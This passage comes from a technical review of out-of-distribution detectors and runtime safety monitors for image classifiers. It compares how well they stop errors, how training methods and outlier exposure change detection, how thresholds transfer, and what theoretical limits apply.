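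Their experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers as normal data. They tested each against three sets of novel classes, three covariate shifts (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three adversarial attacks. With two networks, this gave 54 cases.

They first simulated a perfect OOD monitor, which flags every shifted image and no normal ones, and measured the share of the classifier's errors that it stopped. Even this monitor stopped a median of less than 93% of the errors on novel classes, and it stopped a smaller share under covariate shifts and attacks.

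The errors it misses are the classifier's mistakes on normal images. Suppose a test has equal numbers of normal and shifted images, and the classifier's error rates on them are e and e′. Then

share of errors stopped = e′ / (e + e′)

share of alarms that stop an error = e′

For novel classes, e′ is 1, so an error rate of 7.5% on normal images lowers the share of errors stopped to 93%. For the photographs that the ResNet-34 classified with 55.2% accuracy, e is 6.3% and e′ is 44.8%. A perfect OOD monitor would stop 88% of the errors, but more than half of its alarms would cancel a correct answer.

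The result therefore depends on how common shifted images are, and tests usually contain far more of them than a deployed system would receive. If one input in a thousand belongs to a new class and the classifier gets 5% of the others wrong, 100,000 inputs produce 5,095 errors. A perfect novelty monitor stops the 100 errors on new-class inputs, or about 2% of the total.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, the box monitor, MSP, energy, and versions of MSP and energy that use ReAct's clipped features. For each pair, they tested statistically whether one monitor consistently beat the other across the 54 cases. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such clear lead in catching OOD images. ReAct's benefit was also easier to see when they counted errors.

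They conclude that the best monitor for OOD inputs is not always the best for errors, which is a weaker claim than that it usually isn't. The comparison also gave the other five monitors an advantage they wouldn't have in use. The box monitor needs no threshold, while the others used the threshold that best balanced missed detections and false alarms, which an engineer can find only with labelled test data.

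Judging monitors by the errors they stop also supports leaving out the training images that the classifier gets wrong, as the original box monitor does. A few such images can stretch a box. When Guérin and colleagues tested this step, it raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

Novelty detection is still necessary. Every answer on a new class is wrong, so a monitor that aims to stop errors must flag every new class. A test that counts errors can't check this if it contains only familiar classes, and Guérin and colleagues note that papers on error detection rarely include OOD inputs. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues, largely the same group, support counting errors but recommend testing on every kind of threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may catch errors from one cause and miss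 those from another.

A better novelty score can still make a worse error monitor, as with the largest logit on ImageNet-OOD.

### Why BROAD's rankings looked stable

Guille-Escuret and colleagues claim that the ranking of scores barely changes between detecting shifts and detecting errors, but this holds better for some corruptions than for others. The table compares the rankings of all 17 scores on ResNet-50 in the two tests.

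| Corruption | Classifier's accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | 5.7% | 0.84 |
| Blur | 15.0% | 0.91 |
| Snow | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 55.6% | 0.41 |

BROAD's error test leaves out shifted images that the classifier gets right and unshifted images that it gets wrong, like the foggy sign read correctly and the clear sign misread. These two cases most clearly separate OOD detection from error detection. With heavy grain, the classifier gets almost every image wrong, so leaving out the few correct ones hardly changes the test. With raised brightness, the test leaves out more than half of the shifted images. MSP then rises from 13th place to second, and the all-layer Mahalanobis distance falls from fifth to 14th.

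Guérin and colleagues kept both of these groups in their test, and their covariate shifts were often milder, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. When damage is so severe that almost every shifted image causes an error, a ranking for one task mostly works for the other. It seems to work poorly for milder damage, though brightness is the only milder corruption in BROAD.

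### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept that someone might want to detect new classes, but object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's features and confidence are the wrong tools for it. A network can learn to separate cars from trucks without learning what distinguishes either from a dog.

Feature-based scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, but inputs from a new class may not produce them. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

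They then asked how much better a feature-based detector could do on networks trained on ImageNet. For each OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to separate its features from those of normal images. An engineer would need examples of the new classes to do this. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet. With the largest network, a vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five points below 100%.

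Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible for any feature-based method, but the experiment shows only that a linear rule can't remove it. In the toy example from the first section, haze halves the spread of a feature without changing its average. No linear rule on that feature can achieve an AUROC above 50%, but flagging images whose values are close to the average achieves 70.5%.

Another experiment supports their argument more strongly. They reduced the features to a small number of principal directions, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But on a vision transformer, the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made textures and plants harder to detect. The features often contained the necessary information, but an engineer who hasn't seen the new classes can't tell which directions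 to use.

Confidence-based scores measure how strongly the network's output favors one known label over the others. Some familiar images are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs with several objects, and confidence-based scores separated these from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Some new images also produce high confidence, and the network's confidence on striped textures was much the same as on normal photographs. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP missed an average of 66.5% of the OOD images at a 5% false alarm rate.

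Some of these failures matter less if the aim is to stop errors. The classifier is probably wrong more often on ambiguous photographs, so there is some reason to flag them. Li and colleagues also tested a language model trained on MNLI. At a 5% false alarm rate, MSP missed 95.6% of the texts from SNLI, about the same as random flagging. But SNLI uses the same three labels as MNLI, so if the model classifies those texts correctly, an error monitor should accept them.

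Confident errors on new classes are failures under all three views. In another test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

### Common fixes and where they fail

Li and colleagues tried several common remedies, and each helped in some cases without solving the problem:

- Combining scores: ViM, and a simple sum of MSP and Mahalanobis distance, helped on textures but gave no consistent gain on plants or ImageNet-OOD.
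- Outlier exposure: this trains the classifier to be undecided on a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection on most sets of new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with a changed appearance.
- An "other" class: a network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then detected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
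- Larger networks and more training data: detection improved, but slowly on new classes similar to the known ones.

Ensembles rely on disagreement among several plausible versions of a model. Li and colleagues point out that more training data makes these versions agree, even though new classes are just as likely to appear. They trained a linear layer on fixed features to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated the uncertainty in its weights. With more data, the uncertainty shrank and detection got worse. This result is less conclusive for whole networks, because different networks can agree on all the training data and still disagree about unfamiliar inputs.

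A generative model learns how likely each input is under the training data, which seems more direct but isn't enough to determine how likely an input is to be OOD. That probability depends on p(x | OOD) / p(x), and the training data gives no information about the numerator. In an example from Li and colleagues, in-distribution values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD values follow the same distribution shifted to mean 2. A perfect model of the in-distribution data flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%, but a very poor model centred far to the left reaches 92.1% because it flags large values.

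The poor model does better only because the OOD values happen to lie to the right. If they were centred at −2, its AUROC would be 7.9%, while the accurate model would still get 85.5%. The best detector therefore depends on which OOD inputs arrive, which is a reason to be cautious about any general claim for a detector. The example doesn't show that an engineer should prefer a poor model of normal data.

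Li and colleagues consider an "other" class the most natural solution if developers can collect examples that represent the inputs the system will receive. They also suggest that for mild changes, such as noise or data from a new hospital, it is often better to make the classifier robust to the change than to detect it.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues built separate monitors for different kinds of problem. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they count its answer as wrong if it misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't closely match it.

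- The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation lie within the range that the system was designed for.
- The unfamiliar-data monitor compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges with the training images. It doesn't use the network.
- The model-error monitor is a box monitor on the network's outputs, fitted only to correct detections.

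They tested these on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't seen. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table shows each monitor's results as a percentage of all images.

| Monitor | Wrong answers stopped | Wrong answers missed | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Unfamiliar data | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model errors | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
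| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because the gains from combining them nearly match the sum of the individual gains. However, random alarms would produce the same pattern. The operating-conditions monitor flagged 20.5% of the images and stopped wrong answers on 4.6% of all images, while flagging as many at random would stop them on 4.1%. The unfamiliar-data monitor was also barely better than random flagging (4.1% against 3.9%). Only the model-error monitor did much better (4.0% against 2.1%).

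The team then corrupted the images. Each monitor's cells show the wrong answers it stopped, then the right answers it discarded, both again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Network wrong | Unfamiliar data | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, medium | 26.1 | 19.9 / 58.7 | 5.7 / 8.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |
| Brightness, heavy | 60.5 | 60.5 / 39.5 | 20.4 / 9.8 |
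| Noise, light | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 |
| Noise, heavy | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |

In medium fog, the network was still right on 73.9% of the images, but the unfamiliar-data monitor discarded about four in five of those right answers. With noise, the monitor flagged nearly every image, so it stopped all the errors without distinguishing them from right answers. It hardly reacted to medium frosted blur, although that blur nearly doubled the network's error rate.

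The model-error monitor did worse than random flagging on heavy noise. It flagged 46% of right answers and only 6% of wrong ones. This is probably because it examines the runways the network detects, and when noise hides the runway completely, there may be no detection to examine.

The study also shows that which monitor handles an input depends partly on the available sensors. The system's specified operating conditions exclude fog, so a foggy image should trigger the operating-conditions monitor. But the dataset doesn't record the weather, so the unfamiliar-data monitor had to detect fog instead.

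Dario and colleagues accept the high rejection rate on corrupted images because such images are rare. But even on the ordinary test images, the three monitors together discarded 39% of the network's correct answers, and the team considers the system's availability too low for safety-critical use.

### From errors to accidents

The number of errors a monitor stops is only a proxy for the number of accidents it prevents. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, which introduced the measures used in the landing study, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) tested a simulated car that brakes when its network detects a pedestrian in its path or when a monitor raises an alarm. They ran the same scenario 53 times with different image faults. The monitor did well on detection errors, stopping about three-quarters of them and discarding correct answers on only 6.5% of frames,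 but it prevented half of the accidents and cut the time the car spent driving by 80%.

Much of this difference arises because a single alarm stops the car and ends the run. Each run could last up to 220 frames. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 89% of runs would end early.

False alarms can also be dangerous. In another of their tests, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site in a city, and the monitor rejected sites that looked unsafe. If the monitor rejected every site the network proposed, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was, even above a road.

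## How training and tuning affect what a detector can detect

Developers can make a detector specific to one kind of shift when they train the classifier, add sample outliers to that training, or use outliers to choose the detector's settings and threshold.

### One network design, 56 ways of training it

Researchers usually develop detectors on one or two standard networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested how much the choice of network matters by running 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but by different methods. Twenty-two of the networks were trained on altered or blended photographs, 15 came from a series of adversarial training runs, and ten used newer recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy. Seven used contrastive or similar methods, which first train the features and then fit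 the final layer. The last two were the original ResNet-50 and a network whose filters kept random weights.

The eight OOD datasets fall into four categories:

- Near: new classes that resemble ImageNet's (SSB-hard and NINCO).
- Far: less similar new classes (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O).
- Extreme: handwritten digits and small grey pictures of clothing (MNIST and FashionMNIST).
- Synthetic: simple artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failure.

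Only the synthetic category contains something other than novel classes. No label fits its images, so they are closest to what the traffic-sign study called anomalies. The extreme category combines new classes with a drastic change in appearance. None of the datasets shows known classes in a changed form, so the results don't show how training affects the detection of changes caused by fog or a new scanner.

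Krumpl and colleagues used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible sources. Some variation comes from a single factor, as when all detectors do worse on near classes. Some comes from an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose detector A scores 90% on one network and 70% on a second, while detector B scores 70% on the first and 90% on the second. Both detectors average 80%, and so do both networks, so all the variation comes from how the detectors and networks are paired.

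| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| OOD category | 34.2% |
| Pairing of network and detector | 21.1% |
| Network alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |
| Pairing of detector and category | 5.3% |
| Pairing of network and category | 3.4% |
| Combination of all three | 8.7% |
| Differences between datasets in the same category | 10.6% |

The OOD category has the largest share, mainly because near classes are hard for every detector. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near classes, the OOD category's share fell to 6.6% (6.8% in the paper's table) and the network-detector pairing's share rose to 33.4% (33.9% in the table). When they left out any other category instead, the OOD category's share stayed between 31% and 42%.

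Only 7.1% of the variation comes from some detectors being better than others overall, and three times as much depends on which network the detector runs on. The pairing of detector and category accounts for just 5.3%, but three of the four categories consist of new classes, so a study that included corrupted or restyled images might well find a larger share.

For many detectors, AUROC also varied more from network to network on extreme and synthetic images, which should be easy to detect, than on near classes. A detector that seems stable on near classes may therefore become unreliable on sensor faults when developers change the training recipe.

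### Why better training can make detection worse

More accurate classifiers tended to give better detection up to about 76% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. Above that, the trend turned slightly negative. A network trained with AugMix classified 77.6% of normal images correctly and had an average AUROC of 89.7% over all detectors and datasets. One trained with TorchVision 2, a newer training recipe, reached 80.9% accuracy but an average AUROC of only 74.3%.

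TorchVision 2 includes two common techniques, MixUp and CutMix. MixUp trains the network on blends of two photographs, with their labels blended to match, and CutMix pastes part of one photograph into another. The next table shows the false alarm rate, in per cent, at a threshold that catches 95% of the iNaturalist images.

| Training | Accuracy | Largest logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 30.6 | 16.8 |
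| MixUp | 77.6 | 57.7 | 40.5 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 70.9 | 58.5 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9 | 77.5 | 88.6 |

ReAct's clipping works on the original network because normal and new images produce different patterns of large features. The newer training recipes made the feature vectors shorter and less varied, and the difference between those patterns faded. Badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain ReAct's worse results on the newer networks, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned it for each network.

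Detectors that use distances or the relations between features were less affected. GRAM, which measures how features vary together at several layers, lost only 1.7 points of AUROC on average compared with the original network. But GRAM was no better than chance at separating the classifier's mistakes on normal images from its correct answers, with an AUROC of 50.0% compared with 84.8% for MSP.

### The length of the feature vector

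The shorter feature vectors matter because several popular scores rely on the length of these vectors. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, projected the features of two networks into two dimensions and found that images of known classes lay further from the origin than images of new classes. They attribute this to the network learning features that respond to familiar objects, so that unfamiliar ones trigger weaker responses.

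The largest logit and the energy score pick this up directly. If the final layer has no constant term, each logit is

zₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖h‖ cos θₖ

where wₖ holds the layer's weights for class k and θₖ is the angle between wₖ and the feature vector h. Halving the length of h halves every logit.

Other shifts might not shorten the vector. Suppose wₖ has length 1, and a normal image's feature vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.8 with wₖ. The logit is then 8. An image from a new class with the same cosine but a length of 6 gives 4.8, and the detector flags it. A new camera might rotate the vector around wₖ without changing its length, and the logit would stay at 8. Higher contrast might lengthen the vector to 12 at the same cosine, and the logit of 9.6 would make the image look more normal than the original. Something like this may explain why the energy score did worse than chance on high-contrast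 digits in the *Monitizer* test.

Wang and colleagues also recorded the strongest response in each block of a network trained on CIFAR-10 classes. Held-out classes from the same dataset produced unusual responses only in the later blocks. Images of house numbers produced very unusual responses in the early blocks and more normal ones later, so a score that uses only the last layer misses the early difference.

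On ImageNet, however, the length of the feature vector was more useful for detecting changes in appearance than new classes. Switching from MSP to the largest logit raised the AUROC from 64.6% to 67.9% on corrupted photographs and from 80.5% to 86.7% on restyled ones, but by only about 0.1 points on new classes. This agrees with the finding from ImageNet-OOD that the largest logit reacts more to style than MSP does. So a short feature vector is a general sign of unfamiliarity, and whether a particular shift produces one has to be tested.

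Training can also weaken this signal for one kind of shift and leave it intact for another. When Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with MixUp, the largest logit's AUROC for detecting images from other datasets fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. For held-out classes from the same or closely related datasets, it hardly changed, going from 90.3% to 90.6%. A developer who tested only on held-out classes would have missed the drop.

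### Training on sample outliers

Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, adds unrelated images to the classifier's training. The network minimises

E[−log p_y(x)] + λ · E[−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

where x is a normal image with label y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term rewards correct answers on normal images. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on an outlier. With ten classes, it is then 2.3, and it rises to 6.1 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

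For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers were random web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the source of CIFAR's images. MSP's average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. The test datasets were separate from the training outliers.

The type of outlier used in training affected what the network learned to detect. Using photographs as outliers improved the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC on images of random two-valued noise from 79.9% to 99.8%. But when Hendrycks and colleagues used normal images with added noise as the outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also found that giving more weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test images but made detection of noise slightly worse. Training with 30 classes of outliers worked better than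 training with ten, but going beyond 50 made little difference.

#### Results at ImageNet scale

Wang and colleagues found the same large gains on small images. Training with 300,000 random photographs as outliers raised the AUROC of the largest logit on six datasets from 94.4% to 98.6%, which leaves little room for improvement. They then trained ResNet-50s on larger images, with outliers from either Places (a collection of scenes) or YFCC15M (a large collection of web photographs). They tested new classes and covariate shifts separately, and the detector had to flag both. The table gives the AUROC of the largest logit in per cent.

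| Test images | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Restyled ImageNet classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| New ImageNet classes, easier | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| New ImageNet classes, harder | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| New types of bird, car and aircraft | 86.2 | 81.7 | 73.6 |

Training on scenes improved detection of new ImageNet classes by 0.5 to 2.1 points but reduced detection of both covariate shifts by about six points. A developer who tested only on new ImageNet classes would have seen only the small improvement. Using YFCC15M made every result worse.

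Averaged over the two covariate shifts, AUROC was 77.3% with ordinary training, 71.2% with Outlier Exposure using Places, and 73.1% with Outlier Exposure using YFCC15M. For new classes, the eight individual results average 84.1%, 81.0% and 74.2%, respectively. The paper's summary lists the last two averages as 80.8% and 71.1%, which makes Outlier Exposure look somewhat worse than the individual results do.

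The lower AUROC on restyled images would be welcome if the classifier classified those images accurately, as supporters of full-spectrum detection want. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Li and colleagues, Outlier Exposure also made the classifier less accurate on such images. On Wang and colleagues' combined measure, which rewards accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, the network trained with YFCC15M scored 0.623 with MSP, below the ordinary network's 0.661.

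#### How similar the outliers need to be

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between small and large benchmarks to overlap between the training outliers and the test images. They measured how far each test image's features were from those of the nearest training outliers. Detection got worse as a dataset's average distance increased, and a second measure of distance showed the same pattern. The nearest match to a test image was typically a training outlier on the small benchmarks, but often not on the large ones.

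A correlation across datasets could have other causes, since images far from the outliers may be harder to detect for unrelated reasons. Changing only the outliers is a better test. When the team replaced the 300,000 random photographs with YFCC15M on the small benchmarks, AUROC on other datasets fell only from 98.6% to 97.6%. On held-out classes, it fell from 93.6% to 88.6%, below the 90.3% achieved with ordinary training. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure with natural photographs didn't help a CIFAR-10 network detect MNIST digits, which look nothing like photographs.

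Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that training and test outliers need not be similar. In their example, training a house-number classifier with natural photographs as outliers made it better at rejecting emojis, raising its AUROC from 96.4% to 99.8%. The two positions may be compatible. House numbers are a narrow category, so a network can learn to make low-confidence predictions for almost anything that isn't a digit, whereas ImageNet's classes are so broad that a few million scenes can't represent everything outside them.

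The outliers also need to resemble the normal images in style. Hendrycks and colleagues improved text detectors by editing the outliers to look more like normal text, because the network could otherwise use superficial clues to tell the two apart. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same problem in image detectors, which tend to learn the covariate shift between datasets when the outliers come from another dataset. This is of limited use for catching other covariate shifts, because the network learns one particular change in appearance, as it did with the added noise.

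Taking the outliers from the same collection removes that shortcut, but the task is still hard. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. Outlier Exposure reached an average AUROC of 85.8%, well below the near-perfect results on small images.

### Tuning on one set of outliers and testing on another

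A developer who leaves the network alone can still tie the detector to particular outliers by using them to choose its settings. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured the effect with three datasets at a time:

1. Train the underlying model on normal images.
2. Use a set of outliers, for example clothing, to choose the detector's threshold and other settings.
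3. Test the detector on an equal mix of normal images and a different set of outliers, for example letters.

They drew the outliers from seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, which gave 308 combinations. For comparison, they ran the usual two-dataset test, which uses the same outliers for tuning and testing, on 46 pairs.

A network trained directly to separate normal images from outliers failed most clearly. It was almost perfect on new images from the outlier set it was trained on, but its average accuracy on a different set was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. In general, the more freedom a method had to adapt to the tuning outliers, the more the two-dataset test overstated its accuracy. MSP has only a threshold to set, so it could adapt less. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy stayed below 80%.

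Even a single threshold can transfer badly. Suppose a detector's scores on normal images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on the tuning outliers have the same spread around 4. The best threshold is 2, which gives 97.7% accuracy on an equal mix of normal images and outliers. If the outliers the detector receives after deployment score around 1 instead, with the same spread, it catches only 15.9% of them, and its accuracy falls to 56.8%. A threshold of 0.5 would have given 69.1%. The AUROC for these outliers is 76% regardless of the threshold, so a benchmark that reports only AUROC doesn't show the accuracy lost to a badly placed threshold.

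The direction of a detector's rule is also a setting. Shafaei and colleagues included a reconstruction monitor and noticed that its error on outliers could be unusually low as well as unusually high. They therefore flagged an image when

(e − μ)² > τ

where e is the reconstruction error, μ is a chosen centre and τ is the threshold. This improved accuracy. The same change might have helped the reconstruction monitor that caught snow on road signs but accepted fog, although its effect would depend on how far the errors on foggy signs fell below the normal range.

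Shafaei and colleagues recommend tuning on as wide a variety of outliers as possible and preferring methods that adapt little to them. They tested on small images, and because they advise choosing datasets with no labels in common, their results cover transfer between sets of unfamiliar images, including noise, but not known classes photographed with a new camera. OpenOOD's rule of tuning on separate new classes has the same limitation. Setting the threshold from normal images alone avoids depending on any outlier set, but the developer still doesn't know what share of fog or sensor faults the monitor will miss.

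## Detectors meant to cover several kinds of shift

Proofs show that no monitor can catch every kind of shift in full generality, so developers have to guess which kinds will occur. The proofs do not rule out a monitor that covers a stated list of shifts.

### What no detector can guarantee

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that every detector that judges one input at a time has some shift on which it does no better than random flagging. The proof also assumes that different inputs can share the same score, at least over a range of scores that normal inputs often produce. The result holds even if the score uses perfect knowledge of P, the distribution of normal inputs.

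Under these conditions there is always a distribution Q, different from P, for which the detection rate equals the false alarm rate at every threshold. Q can be constructed by moving probability between inputs that have the same score, which leaves the distribution of scores unchanged. For example, suppose a car's camera normally produces 1,000 equally likely images, and the monitor's score is log P(x). If the camera freezes on one of them, all the probability moves to that image, but every frame still gets the usual score.

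The second condition is hard to avoid because, once a developer fixes the threshold, the alarm is itself a score with only two values, and many inputs share each of them. Using several scores reduces the blind spots, but different images can still produce the same list of scores. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds that two different shifts can produce the same distribution of a score, so that score can't be used to tell the shifts apart either.

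However, different detectors miss different shifts. A monitor that flagged only the frozen frame would catch the frozen camera with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, but its developer would have to know in advance which frame the camera will freeze on. In general, if the developer knows Q exactly, the ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the best possible score for detecting that shift, but it detects some other shifts less well.

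Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also show that detection can't be perfect if some shifted inputs could have come from the normal data. When the new sign in the toy example moves u by 4, the two bell curves overlap slightly, and even the best threshold, 2, leaves 2.3% of each group misclassified. But if normal data could never produce the shifted inputs, a perfect model of P gives them zero density and separates them completely. The team thinks this is true of the usual novelty benchmarks, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution. They therefore blame estimation error, rather than a theoretical limit, when a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training data.

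In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether an algorithm that learns only from normal data can be guaranteed to find a good detector. Under the standard they used, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the algorithm's error must, with enough data, come close to the lowest error of any rule in H, the set of rules it can choose from. It must do this for every pair of normal and OOD distributions in some allowed family.

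They found a necessary condition, which the proofs in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) use in this form:

min R = (1 − π) · min R_in + π · min R_out

Here π is the share of OOD inputs, R_in and R_out are a rule's error rates on normal and OOD inputs, R is its overall error rate, and each minimum (strictly, an infimum) is over the rules in H. The condition therefore requires one rule that does about as well on each group as the best rule for that group alone. It fails when normal and OOD inputs overlap. In the toy example, accepting everything makes no errors on normal signs and flagging everything makes none on new signs, so the right side is zero. No single rule does both, and the left side is 2.3% when there are equal numbers of normal and new signs.

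Learning can fail even without overlap. For one known class and a finite number of possible inputs, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that detection is learnable only if H contains every possible rule, except perhaps the one that flags everything. With ten possible images, there are 1,024 rules, and H must contain at least 1,023 of them. If the right rule is missing, the algorithm must choose one that flags too much or too little, and the better choice depends on OOD inputs it has never received.

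These theorems rule out a guarantee for a whole family of shifts, but they don't predict how often a detector will miss fog or a new scanner. A detector without a guarantee may still catch most of the shifts that occur. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the earlier theory highly pessimistic. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, they show that several negative results become positive under non-uniform learnability, a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case.

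### What breadth costs

A broad detector, even when one is possible, is less sensitive to each kind of shift. The monitor in the original toy example used only u and missed the new camera, which changed v. Suppose it now adds up the squares of d independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal images, and flags an image if the sum exceeds a threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%. The table shows how often it catches a shift of 4 in any one feature.

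| Features in the sum | Threshold | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 98% |
| 2 | 6.0 | 96% |
| 10 | 18.3 | 79% |
| 100 | 124.3 | 29% |

With two features, the monitor catches both the new sign and the new camera, and loses only two points on the sign. With 100 features, ordinary variation in the other 99 hides most of the signal. The monitor mostly misses haze regardless of the number of features, because haze makes the sum smaller. Even with two features, it flags fewer than 2% of hazy images.

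A monitor can do better here by checking the 100 features separately and raising an alarm if any of them is more than 3.47 from zero. Its false alarm rate is also 5%, and it catches the shift of 4 about 72% of the time. If the same total shift is spread evenly, moving every feature by 0.4, this monitor catches only about 10% of images, while the sum still catches 29%. The better rule depends on whether the developer expects changes concentrated in a few features or spread across many.

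### TASTE: looking only for shifts that affect the model

One way to limit the cost is to ignore changes that don't matter to the classifier. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, do this with a Stein operator, a formula that averages to zero on data from one chosen distribution. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives its predicted class, and p(x) the density of the training data. The score is

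L f(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f describes how f responds to each pixel, and Δf is the sum of the second derivatives. The vector ∇log p points towards more typical images. Kozyra and Reinert estimate it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They subtract the average score on training data to correct for errors in that estimate.

On shifted data with density q, the average of the uncorrected score is

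−E_q[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))]

so it measures only the part of the shift that lies along directions in which f is sensitive.

The simplest test trains a network to predict x₂ − x₁ from two independent standard normal features. For a perfect predictor, Δf is 0 and ∇f is (−1, 1), so the score is x₁ − x₂. Raising both features by 7.07 leaves the average score at 0 and the correct answers unchanged. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ by 7.07 moves the data just as far but gives an average score of 14.1. In the experiment, the trained network's error and the average score were highest for shifts in the same directions, while the density of the data hardly varied with direction.

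A test on handwritten digits gave a similar result. Moving the digits around within a larger frame changed neither accuracy nor the average score, but rotating them lowered accuracy and raised the score. Both experiments average over a set of inputs, and Kozyra and Reinert warn that such results don't ensure reliable detection of individual inputs.

They also scored single images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives each group's average AUROC in per cent. "Perturbations" are mostly geometric changes, such as rotation and scaling, and "other datasets" are house numbers, scenes and textures.

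| Detector | Adversarial | Corruptions | Perturbations | Other datasets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 61.4 | 61.9 | 59.5 | 76.5 | 63.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 58.2 | 58.8 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 60.6 |
| ViM | 55.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 | 81.7 | 60.8 |
| Energy | 35.5 | 62.6 | 61.1 | 85.2 | 58.7 |
| MSP | 35.8 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 80.3 | 57.5 |

TASTE has the best overall average because it avoids the reversal that MSP and energy show on adversarial images. Without adversarial images, the plain average of the other three groups is 66.0% for TASTE, 67.1% for MSP and 69.6% for energy. TASTE's AUROC on adversarial images ranged from 43.3% to 86.1% depending on the attack. The test also expects detectors to flag every altered image, which penalises a detector designed to ignore harmless changes. Counting only the images the classifier got wrong would have tested that aim more fairly.

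Estimating Δf on ImageNet took too much computation, so Kozyra and Reinert dropped it. They also tried a version that computes the remaining term for all 1,000 classes. Because the probabilities add up to one, these 1,000 values add up to zero, so this version sums only the 50 largest and the 50 smallest. It scored 84.9% on other datasets, compared with 68.2% for the single-class version and 92.6% for Mahalanobis distance. On adversarial images it scored 77.4% and Mahalanobis distance 67.9%. Its overall average was 79.9%, against 76.1% for Mahalanobis distance, but that average covers ten attacks and only five other datasets. Weighting the two groups equally would shrink the lead from 3.8 points to 0.9. The test did not include ImageNet corruptions.

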